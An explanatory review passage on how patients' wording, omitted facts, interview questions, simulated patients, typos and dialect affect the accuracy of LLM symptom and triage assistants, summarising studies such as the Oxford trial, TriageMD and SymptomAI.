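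The voices are also artificial. The physicians rated the cultural accounts the least realistic, though their ratings agreed poorly, and nobody from those communities reviewed the accounts. The shopkeeper complains that everyday words "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket". Few people talk to a doctor like that, so the 9.6-point gap is a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost with real patients.

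### What narrowed the gap

Singh and colleagues tried several remedies. This table gives the main results, averaged over 11 models.

| Method | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step first | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning plus the instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
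| Fill in a fixed form, answer from the form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Fill in a fixed form, answer from the form and the account | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, answer from the rewrite | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The instruction was for the model to ignore how the patient described the symptoms and focus on the objective facts. It narrowed the gap by 14%, but only because answers to prompts in the clinical voice got worse. Adding step-by-step reasoning increased the reduction to 22%.

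Rewriting took two calls to the same model. In the first, the model turned the patient's account into a third-person case in standard terminology, with instructions to keep every symptom, denial, number, medicine and finding, to drop money worries, family pressures, emotion and metaphor, and to add nothing. In the second, the model answered from the rewrite without seeing the original account. Rewriting halved the gap. For the shopkeeper's cultural account, eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease, up from two. For the socioeconomic account, the number rose from two to five.

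The models answered 58.6% of the patient accounts correctly whether they rewrote them first or reasoned step by step without a rewrite. The gap in accuracy between the clinical voice and patients' accounts is smaller with rewriting, mainly because step-by-step reasoning also improved answers to the clinical voice and rewriting did not. Rewriting did make the models more likely to give the same answer to the same facts in different voices. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

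Rewriting does not work with every model. OpenBioLLM, a model trained for medicine, could not reliably produce rewrites or forms, and its accuracy fell from about 47% to 10% when it had to rewrite first. The researchers left it out of the averages above. Rewriting raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points across the other 11 models, but lowered it by 1.2 points when OpenBioLLM was included.

The model used the patient's account to fill in a fixed form with fields such as age, sex, main complaint, onset, symptoms present and absent, test results and medicines. The form closed about as much of the gap as the rewrite, but it was 7.1 points less accurate overall and worse in all 11 models. Even for the patient voices, accuracy was lower with the form than with no help.

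The form probably did worse because it left out more information. An LLM that checked a sample of the outputs judged that the forms kept 72% to 80% of the facts, depending on the voice, and the rewrites 81% to 96%. The form had no field for home remedies or exposures, and its prompt told the model to remove home remedies, whereas the rewriting prompt asked for both. A better-designed form might do better, so the result doesn't prove that prose is always safer. Adding a reasoning step and medical tools such as risk calculators to the form reduced accuracy to 50.8% across all voices, compared with 57.9% for answering directly.

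Some of the benefit of rewriting came from the wording of the question. The second call always included the exam's question, such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?", while a patient account might end with "What's going on with me?" In the 207 cases where both patient accounts already contained the exam's question, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the other cases.

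Patients' questions can also be leading. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments in positive and negative terms, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Two answers to the same positive question drew the same conclusion from the evidence 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. The effect of this framing did not differ significantly between technical and plain wording. Translating a patient's question into medical terms would therefore probably not remove the effect unless the rewrite also made the question neutral.

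### Details the patient never gave

The models added many details in their rewrites despite instructions to add nothing. Singh and colleagues found that 34% of the rewrites of the two patient voices stated an age the patient had not given, and half of these ages were wrong by eight years or more. A vital sign, lab value or dose missing from the account appeared in 29% of rewrites of the socioeconomic voice, 19% of those of the cultural voice and 8% of those of the clinical voice. The rate of invention in patient-voice rewrites ranged from 5% for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Mistral's Ministral 8B.

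The prompt may have encouraged the models to add ages that patients had not given. It asked for a case written "the way a USMLE case is written" (the USMLE is the US medical licensing exam). All 1,000 exam cases open with the patient's age because the researchers selected only cases that do. The models therefore had to imitate a format that starts with an age, but omit the age if the patient had not given one. Only about half of the patient accounts lacked an explicit age, so the models seem to have added one more often than they left it out.

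The models may have memorized some of the invented values, since about 12% matched the original exam question, which is public and may have been in their training data. A real patient's account has no such original, but a model could still fill gaps with details typical of the textbook disease, which would make the patient look like a clearer case than they are.

In other projects, software fills in such details on purpose. In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, an LLM turned answers from a German-language triage system into prose cases for health professionals. Where the system had recorded only a range for age, pain or duration, the LLM wrote a specific value to make the case seem realistic. One example describes a two-year-old boy with ear pain of 5 out of 10. Choosing a value is reasonable for a made-up case, but in a real patient's record "5 out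 of 10" would look like something the family had said.

Earlier models had this problem too. HealthDay's *AI Came Close to Residents, Medical Students With Clinical Reasoning in Studies* (2023) describes a Stanford study in which ChatGPT wrote patient histories from interviews with hypothetical patients. The 30 senior physicians who graded the histories found 10% acceptable when ChatGPT had a short prompt. With a much more detailed prompt, they found 43% acceptable, about the same as for doctors in training. ChatGPT sometimes made up a patient's age or gender, more often with the weaker prompts. Better prompts evidently help, but small models still failed often with Singh and colleagues' detailed prompt, which explicitly banned additions.

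Even in a multiple-choice test, each medically relevant detail added lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point in the sample that the researchers audited. Rewrites of the patient voices contained two or three such additions on average. About 30% of these additions were stock negatives such as "no known drug allergies". An exam question about the diagnosis does not test whether a statement about allergies is true, but a doctor who relies on a false one may prescribe the wrong drug.

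Rewrites also lose facts. They kept 96% of the facts in the clinical accounts, but only 84% in the socioeconomic accounts and 81% in the cultural ones. Lost facts seem to explain most of the gap that remained after rewriting, because the gap disappeared in the audited sample once the researchers adjusted for how many facts each rewrite had kept. An LLM was the judge in all of these audits, and no clinician checked its work.

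The models followed instructions to omit some details that a clinician might have wanted, such as who had brought the patient in. The shopkeeper came with his son, who was frightened by how his father had changed. When doctors suspect dementia, they usually want to hear from the family, because the patient may not notice the changes. The man also says he delayed coming because of the cost, which would matter to anyone planning his tests and follow-up. Neither detail helps to answer a multiple-choice exam question, so the accuracy figures do not reflect their loss. Singh and colleagues advise against replacing the patient's words with a rewrite in the medical record.

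Rewriting a patient's message in clinical language can also make it seem to come from a clinician. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, described 19 mental health cases to 41 LLMs in the words of a clinician, a family member and the patient. Many models answered the clinician's version as a consulting specialist might, and gave the other two simpler advice with more hedging. If an assistant rewrites a patient's message as a chart note and then asks an LLM for advice, the reply may be written for a professional even though a patient will read it.

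The depression case in that study also shows how much a clinical version can add. The patient writes, "Ive been really depressed for like 4 months now." The clinician's version opens with "Moderate major depressive disorder" and reports the symptoms on "most days", though the patient had not named a disorder, its severity or how many days were bad. Flathers and colleagues wrote it this way on purpose because clinicians name diagnoses, but an assistant that made the same change would be diagnosing the patient while appearing only to translate. The named diagnosis may also explain part of the difference in the models' answers.

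### Tests on the strongest models

The models that Singh and colleagues tested are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, but much weaker than the leading commercial models of 2026. Xia (2026) tested several of the leading models in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*. Xia produced six versions of each of 400 real outpatient and emergency cases from a hospital in Shanghai: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, in dialect, and highly health-literate. All six contained the same facts about the onset, trigger, symptoms and what the patient did not have. Each version was in both Chinese and English, and each model diagnosed every version three times.

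The style made almost no difference to accuracy. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra was correct in 97.9% to 99.1% of cases depending on the style, Claude Fable 5.2 in 97.5% to 98.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon in 96.7% to 97.8%. The accuracy of two somewhat weaker models, Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol, varied by just under 3 percentage points. The English results were similar.

Xia's results for small models complicate the conclusion that stronger models have solved the problem. Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 1.5 4B were correct in only about 54% to 66% of cases, yet their accuracy varied by only 2 to 3 points between styles. Xia reports these results only descriptively, because the two models' answers changed so much from one run to the next. Still, if small models handled patients' voices poorly, their accuracy should have been visibly lower for some styles.

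The two studies' materials probably explain part of the difference. Xia's versions kept strictly to the facts, and even the longest were less than twice as long as the neutral ones. Singh and colleagues' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical voice and mixed the symptoms with family, money and home remedies. Xia's models also always received the patient's sex, age group and hospital department, and the 35 conditions were common ones with typical symptoms. Together the results suggest that everyday wording alone does little harm, but that long personal accounts with extra material are harder to read, at least for small models.

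Xia also compared the full text of the answers and found that they differed no more between styles than between repeated runs in the same style. This is weaker evidence for the main result than the accuracy figures. Xia calls the measure semantic similarity, but it counts shared words, and the English version ignores words of fewer than three letters, including "no".

In the same study, Xia also checked whether the models' answers contained the standard clinical keywords for each case, without asking the models to rewrite the patient's words. For the main symptom, the match rate fell from 40.4% with neutral wording to 10.7% with the poorly educated style, because the models tended to repeat the patient's phrase. For example, they wrote "a heavy pressure in the chest" where the reference had "retrosternal crushing pain". Xia treats the two as equivalent and concludes that keyword counts exaggerate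 the loss of information. That is mostly fair, though "retrosternal" locates the pain more specifically, behind the breastbone.

Neither study shows whether a rewrite would improve the strongest models' diagnoses, because Xia did not test rewriting and Singh and colleagues did not test frontier models. Accuracy on Xia's cases was already near 98%, so a rewrite could add little there. For such models, the better reason to rewrite may be that clinicians can read a short note faster than a long message. Xia limits the accuracy finding to common conditions, typical symptoms and complete records. A patient who types a single sentence into an assistant usually supplies only a few of the facts that each of Xia's cases contained.

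## Asking the questions that fill in missing information

Code matching and rewriting can only work on what the patient has said. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which that is not enough. A patient types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". An assistant could correctly match this to the codes for vomiting and nausea and note that the patient suspects food poisoning. But the patient also has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection because they weren't eating. Vomiting after a missed injection can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment. The patient doesn't mention the injection at first, probably because it seems unrelated to food poisoning.

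Clinicians find missing information by taking the patient's history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new hospital outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured what information is lost when ordinary people describe symptoms to a chatbot. University of Oxford researchers ran the trial online between August and October 2024 with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

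Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Three groups of participants each talked to a different LLM, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

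| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of the chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used chatbots. Chatbot users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

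The models scored about 26 points lower, on average, when chatting with a person than when reading the full scenario. Missing information explains at least part of that gap. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of the 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, which could have pointed to the gallbladder.

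In another pair of conversations, two people told GPT-4o about the same case of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care for a possible subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Even without that detail, a doctor would have worried about the stiff neck, because those three symptoms together can mean meningitis, so the missing detail only partly explains the advice to lie down.

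More was lost afterwards, between the chat and the participant's answer, and it isn't clear that better questions would fix this. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants were little better at picking the right ones, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

The participants were not ill and worked from a written description. Having the description makes it easier to report every symptom, but they could not check details it left out, and they had nothing at stake. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

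*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), the American Academy of Family Physicians' response to this research, concludes that chatbots must get much better at asking about things patients may not know are relevant.

### How an assistant chooses its next question

The simplest method is to ask a fixed list of questions. Medical students learn a standard set for any symptom: where it is, when it began, how severe it is, what it feels like, whether it comes and goes, and what makes it better or worse. Using a list makes sure nobody forgets a basic question. But some of the questions don't suit every symptom, such as where dizziness is located, and a fixed list has no follow-up questions for worrying answers.

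In a flowchart, the patient's answer to a question such as "Is the pain severe?" determines the next question, until the path ends in advice such as "see your doctor". Clinicians can check the whole chart in advance and later trace the path a patient took. But a chart covers only one complaint and only the answers its designers expected.

The third method works from the current list of possible diagnoses and looks for the question that would best separate them. Simtomi, the Korean symptom assistant, does this by calculating probabilities. The basic rule is Bayes' theorem:

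P(condition | answer) = P(answer | condition) × P(condition) / P(answer)

Suppose the assistant puts the chance of angina at 30% for the invented patient whose chest goes tight on the stairs. It could ask whether the tightness fades within a few minutes of resting. Suppose 90% of people with angina would say yes, as would 40% of people whose tightness has another cause (all these numbers are made up). The overall chance of a yes is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.55. A yes raises the probability of angina to 0.27 / 0.55, or 49%, and a no lowers it to 0.03 / 0.45, or about 7%. But asking about tiredness would leave the probability at 30% whatever the answer if 60% of people in both groups would say they feel tired.

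An LLM instructed to narrow down the possibilities imitates this without necessarily doing any arithmetic. It writes a question that would plausibly come next in a medical interview. This approach is flexible because nobody has to list every condition and probability beforehand, but it leaves clinicians no calculation to inspect.

The question that helps most with diagnosis is not always the most urgent one. For example, knowing whether a patient's chest is tight right now does little to identify the cause, but it may determine whether they should call an ambulance. Hua and colleagues therefore instructed their models to start with the few questions most likely to change the assessment of how urgent the case is.

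### One exchange with the invented patient

The patient wrote, "I've been dizzy since Tuesday and my chest goes tight on the stairs, but no real pain." For a different patient, a 25-year-old with chest pain, Hua and colleagues list 17 things to ask about, including coughing blood and recent travel. Few people would answer 17 questions from a chatbot, so the order of the questions matters.

A careful assistant would start with danger signs and ask whether the chest is tight now and whether the patient has fainted. Suppose the answer to both is no, and the tightness fades a minute or two after the patient stops climbing. The assistant then asks when it first happened. The patient says it began in the spring, but this week it has come on after one flight of stairs instead of three. The patient got used to the tightness months ago and had not thought this change worth mentioning, but it makes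 the case urgent, because chest tightness that takes less and less effort to bring on can mean that the blood supply to the heart is getting worse.

The assistant then asks whether the room spins or the patient feels about to faint, and the patient says they feel faint on standing up. When asked about new medicines, the patient says they started a blood pressure tablet on Monday. Such tablets often cause dizziness, and the start date fits with when the dizziness began.

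If the assistant had asked about the dizziness first, it might have found the tablet, explained the main complaint and stopped. A fixed list would run into the same problem if the software applied it only to the first symptom in the message. Because the chest questions came first, the summary could now read:

"The patient has had chest tightness on stairs since spring. It fades within minutes of rest, but this week it came on after one flight instead of three. The patient says there is 'no real pain'. The patient started a blood pressure tablet on Monday and has felt faint on standing since Tuesday. The patient has not been asked about smoking or family history of heart disease."

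Without the last sentence, a clinician could mistake the silence about smoking for a sign that the patient doesn't smoke.

### An assistant that follows flowcharts

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built an assistant called TriageMD from 100 flowcharts in a family medical guide that the American Medical Association published in 2011. *Nature Health* published the study on April 23, 2026. Three LLM-based programs divide the work:

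- One picks the chart. It compares the patient's age, sex and first message with the chart descriptions by cosine similarity, then has GPT-4o-mini choose among the ten nearest, the same retrieve-and-rerank design that matches phrases to codes.
- Another reads each answer and decides whether it is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether it means yes or no, and whether the patient sounds unsure. The assistant moves to the next box only after a definite yes or no.
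- The last puts the chart's next question into friendly language, or asks the patient to clarify.

The assistant picked the right chart 84.66% of the time, compared with 82.14% for cosine similarity alone and 78.40% for the LLM alone. The right chart was among the three most similar in 95.29% of cases, so Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients those three as well.

Mentioning two related symptoms at once, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, was a common cause of wrong choices. This could affect the invented patient, whose dizziness and tight chest may well belong to different charts.

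The opening messages probably made choosing a chart too easy, because LLMs wrote them from each chart's name and description and the assistant searched those same descriptions. Accuracy was 90.6% on messages from GPT-4o but about 80% on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Chat. Liu and colleagues suggest that those two models' messages were more generic. Many real first messages are vaguer still, such as "chest hurt".

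The other headline figure, 99.10% correct steps, comes from 37,200 replies that the researchers generated to questions in the charts. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* describes these as simulated patient interactions, but each was a single reply to a single question, not a whole conversation. The 99.10% also counts every case in which the assistant stayed on the same question and asked again. The table separates these cases for the three kinds of reply that contained an answer.

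| Kind of reply | Moved on correctly | Stayed to ask again | Moved on wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief ("Nope.") | 96.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Detailed | 96.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Hedged ("I doubt it, but I guess it's possible") | 23.5% | 76.2% | 0.3% |

When a patient gives a hedged answer such as "no real pain", the safe response is to ask again, and the assistant rarely moved on when it shouldn't have. But a patient who always hedges would have to confirm about three answers in four. Every question in the charts takes only yes or no, so a patient who feels tightness rather than pain must eventually pick one, and a "no" could lead them away from the advice they need.

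Small errors also add up over a conversation. If 0.9% of steps go wrong independently, about 96% of five-question conversations contain no wrong step, and about 81% also start on the right chart. Real performance could be better, because a wrong chart can still end in sensible advice, or worse, because real patients may be harder to understand. TriageMD cannot yet detect that it is on the wrong chart and start again. Liu and colleagues say it still needs testing with real patients.

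### SymptomAI: interviewing people about their own symptoms

Google tested its experimental assistant on people with symptoms of their own (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026, *SymptomAI*). It offered the assistant to US users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 finished at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five interview styles, all running on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

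| Style | How the assistant behaved |
|---|---|
| Base | Let the participant lead, like an ordinary chatbot |
| Fixed canonical | Asked a set list of standard history-taking questions in at most six turns |
| Flexible canonical | Sought the same facts in its own words and could skip irrelevant questions |
| Dynamic live | Chose its own questions and updated its list of possible diagnoses at every turn |
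| Dynamic final | Chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end |

Participants could report a diagnosis from a doctor or other health professional straight after the chat or two weeks later, and 1,228 did. The researchers selected 517 of these cases for three experienced family physicians to review. The main measure was whether a list of five diagnoses included the reported one.

All four styles that asked questions beat the user-led chat, by 27.57% on average. Which questions they asked mattered less. The two canonical styles, which used a standard list from medical school, together scored 77.5%, and the two dynamic styles, which let the model decide what to ask, scored 72.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

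The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Randomization made the five groups comparable at the start, but only about 9% of people who finished a chat reported a diagnosis, and software then removed conversations that contained too little information. The groups may therefore have lost different kinds of people. Some user-led chats also ended without a list of diagnoses, so the researchers generated one afterwards for an additional analysis. Part of the gap may come from the instruction to produce a list rather than from better questions.

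Breda and colleagues also compared the assistant's diagnoses with the physicians'. For each of the 517 conversations, two physicians read the transcript with the assistant's diagnoses hidden, and each listed five of their own. A third physician then judged all three lists without knowing who had written them. This physician ranked the assistant's list best in just over half of the cases, compared with the one in three expected by chance.

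The assistant's lists were also more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This means that when only one of the two lists contained the reported diagnosis, it was the assistant's rather than a physician's about 72% of the time.

The physicians were at an unusual disadvantage because they could not question or see the participant, or look anything up. Breda and Sunshine (2026), in *SymptomAI*, Google's summary of the study, acknowledge that clinicians might have gathered different information if they had led the interview. The paper argues that this effect is probably small, because the assistant was also ahead in the conversations that the physicians considered complete.

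However, the assistant's lead was largest where the physicians were unsure of their own lists, and the two performed about equally where the physicians were confident. In a clinic, an unsure physician would ask another question, so the comparison is least fair to the physicians in the cases that contribute most to the result. It is good evidence that the model makes better guesses than a doctor from a finished transcript, but it doesn't show which is better at taking a history.

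The diagnoses used as correct answers are also uncertain. Participants reported them from memory and may have misunderstood or misremembered them, and the original clinician could have been wrong. These errors affect the scores of both the assistant and the physicians, so they make the absolute scores less reliable than the comparison between them. Some participants had also lived with a condition for years and already knew which symptoms were important, so they were easier to interview than someone who has just fallen ill.

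The assistant's lists contained the reported diagnosis for 72.6% of all 1,228 participants, according to an automatic grader that the researchers checked against the physicians. Gemini reached 91.5% on 50 short, tidy cases written for testing symptom checkers. The comparable result from the Oxford trial is in the middle row of the table, where models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of chats. Breda and colleagues did not score what participants took away from the lists, which is where the Oxford chatbots' performance dropped the most.

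Patients do not always give informative answers to an assistant's questions. One participant, whose reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition, opened with only "Fatigue". The assistant replied with several questions at once about duration, severity, pattern and other symptoms. The participant answered, "Headache". The assistant asked another set of questions about the headache, and the participant went back to the fatigue, which had lasted about a year. Neither set mentioned weight gain or feeling cold, which are typical of an underactive thyroid. The reviewing physician judged that the conversation never produced enough information to support the diagnosis. Asking one question at a time might have worked better.

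### What newer models ask

The Oxford models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. But the Oxford models found a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario, so a lack of knowledge did not limit their performance. Bean and colleagues expected later models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would do any better.

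In SymptomAI, researchers gave later Gemini models the same finished conversations and asked for new lists of diagnoses. Accuracy rose only slightly, which suggests the information in the transcripts was the main limit. The test could not show whether the newer models would have asked better questions.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave four short scripted cases to OpenAI's chat-latest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in nine of 12 conversations. Eight of the 12 first replies contained three or more useful questions, but these often came with the advice, and a patient who felt unwell might stop reading before reaching them. With a short instruction to ask before advising, the models did not give advice first in any conversation.

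The questions did not improve along with the order. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting case. With it, one did, but it asked about medical conditions in general, not diabetes or insulin. The researchers then ran the case with a simulated patient who revealed facts only when asked. Diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. In a case of calf pain, the long car ride that raised the patient's risk of a blood clot came up in all six conversations.

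The models did best when the first message already sounded alarming. For "chest hurt", all three began with warning signs and asked questions even without the instruction. The invented patient could therefore do worse, because they mentioned the dizziness first and played down the chest symptom with "no real pain". The study had only four cases, with one run for each model and condition, and the researchers did the scoring themselves, unblinded, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

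Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 people for *Towards Better Health Conversations* and found that they valued a chatbot's questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, 130 people then tried both ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version that Google had tuned to ask for missing details, and they rated the tuned version as more helpful, relevant and efficient. The tuned version also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, which may explain some of the higher ratings. The researchers measured what people thought of the answers but did not check whether the answers were right.

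### Why simulated patients give better results than real ones

Many tests of question-asking use an LLM to play the patient, because thousands of conversations with real people would be slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues checked how well this works by rerunning their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. Each simulated patient talked to one of the three chatbots and then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

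The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. They also chose the right level of care more often (57.3% compared with less than 44.2%). This is probably partly because the LLM playing the patient reads the entire scenario closely and restates it clearly, while people skim, forget and leave out what seems unimportant. The LLM is also better at recognizing the right suggestion in the chatbot's reply. Real people sometimes behaved in ways that the simulation's instructions didn't call for. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one apparently held back information to test the chatbot.

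The simulated scores were inflated unevenly and hardly predicted the human ones, so developers cannot rely on them to find the cases that need work. When simulated patients chose the right level of care 10 points more often in one scenario than in another, real participants did so only about 2 to 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human results. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

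*The Average Patient* (2026) later found the same lack of variety in psychiatry. It had 17 models fill in questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. The simulated answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires, the models reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, and neither using larger models nor step-by-step reasoning removed this pattern. This is a serious flaw in a test of history-taking, which needs patients who have one unusual symptom or forget to mention one.

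*Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes a simulated patient built to give vaguer answers. Three physicians compared its replies with those of a standard simulator in 41 conversations. They found the vaguer patient more realistic in 46.3% of cases and the standard one in 24.4%, and rated the rest about equal. However, physicians who read whole conversations noticed that the vaguer patient sometimes revealed a symptom abruptly near the end or suggested its own diagnosis. An assistant may also score differently with real patients than with a simulated one that doctors find more realistic, and only a comparison like the Oxford one can show whether it does.

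## Misspellings, slang, dialects and other languages

Real patients also write less tidily than simulated ones. The invented patient could have typed "dizzy since tues an chest goes tite on stairs, no real pain tho". A nurse would read this the same way as the original sentence, but an LLM may interpret it differently because typos, slang and missing punctuation change its input.

### Typos, tone and gender

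In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes affect language models' advice. They took 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit and made nine altered copies of each. Software added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the whole text in capitals or lower case. An LLM made the language more uncertain or more colorful, swapped the patient's gender or removed references to it. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral.

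An LLM sometimes changes its advice when it gets the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happens. The table shows the remaining change, in percentage points, for six of the nine alterations.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Patient wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Unsure tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
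| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Colorful wording caused the most problems, and typos caused fewer than many people would expect. Overall accuracy did not change, so fewer errors elsewhere must have offset the additional cases of too little care.

After most of the alterations, the models' advice on whether to see a clinician changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly told women not to go. With extra spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for women. Advice on managing at home changed more often for men, but more women wrongly received it. When the researchers removed gender from the text and asked each model to guess it, similar gaps appeared between the patients the model took for women and those it took for men.

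The researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, some of them turned into conversations. Each of seven alterations lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Such similar drops are odd for changes as different as swapping the gender and typing in capitals, and part of the loss may come from the test procedure. An LLM also wrote some of the alterations and sorted the advice into categories, though the researchers checked its work by hand.

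An unsure tone can also change the meaning of a message, since a patient who writes "I think it's maybe my chest" is less certain than one who writes "it's my chest", and a clinician might reasonably respond differently. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Sense and Sensitivity* by comparing five LLMs with ten physicians. Three physicians judged each original case, and the study counted their majority answer as correct. GPT-4o agreed with that answer 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%, but GPT-4o's agreement fell by 10 points when the patient's tone was colorful.

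The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same after the rewording. This selection makes the physicians look steady, so the models' losses are more informative than the comparison with physicians. Across all the alterations, the losses ranged from 1.3 points for MedGemma to 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A model that changes its advice when most physicians would not is probably reacting to the wording.

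The two studies differ on the direction of the errors. In the second, the LLMs recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording made this worse. The first study's main error measures counted only reductions in care, so they could not detect a rise in unneeded visits. Together the studies show that these models are unstable, but neither establishes that informal writing reliably leads to too little care. All the models tested are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

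An assistant can also change the form of a message. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), the same group asked 36 medical students for the same three decisions. The students' decisions varied less than LLMs' when a patient's tone changed. But when the students read an LLM's summary of a simulated interview instead of the original case, they recommended managing the condition at home over 30% more often, and tests or referrals about 20% less often. The LLMs' advice hardly changed between the two formats. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms that the students needed.

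### Rambling accounts

Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, tested longer and messier descriptions. An LLM wrote 3,600 sets of three accounts, each set based on one disease's symptoms. The first account was clean, the second had some digressions and vague dates, and the third was rambling and up to 390 words long. The researchers trained three small language models on clean accounts, then tested them on all three kinds.

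| Kind of account | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Medium noise | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Heavy noise | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

BERT's error rate rose from 1.7% to 20.8%. ClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes, did no better overall than the general models. It was slightly more accurate with heavy noise than with medium noise.

These figures are a poor guide to today's chat assistants. The three models are far smaller and were trained only on clean text, so unfamiliar writing was bound to hurt their performance. Some of the "noise" is also medical information. In one example the correct answer is psoriasis, and the clean account mentions sensitive skin and dented nails. The rambling version adds hives, terrible itching, a high pollen count and a new cat, which might well lead a doctor to consider an allergy. Singh and colleagues'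 cultural and socioeconomic voices, which lowered small models' scores, also changed both content and style.

### Dialect

Dialect can affect the search for relevant documents that many assistants run before their LLM writes an answer. This search uses the same vector comparison that matches phrases to codes. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested six search tools on a collection of 112,165 doctors' answers to patients' questions. They used software to rewrite 4,999 questions in African American Language and collected 647 real questions with features of that dialect. All six tools ranked the doctor's answer lower for the dialect questions than for those in mainstream English.

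Some of the rewritten questions are unconvincing, such as "how might can that renal functions be monitored", which few people of any background would write. The real questions are more natural, but they cover different problems from the mainstream ones, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. The agreement between the two sets is the best evidence that dialect matters.

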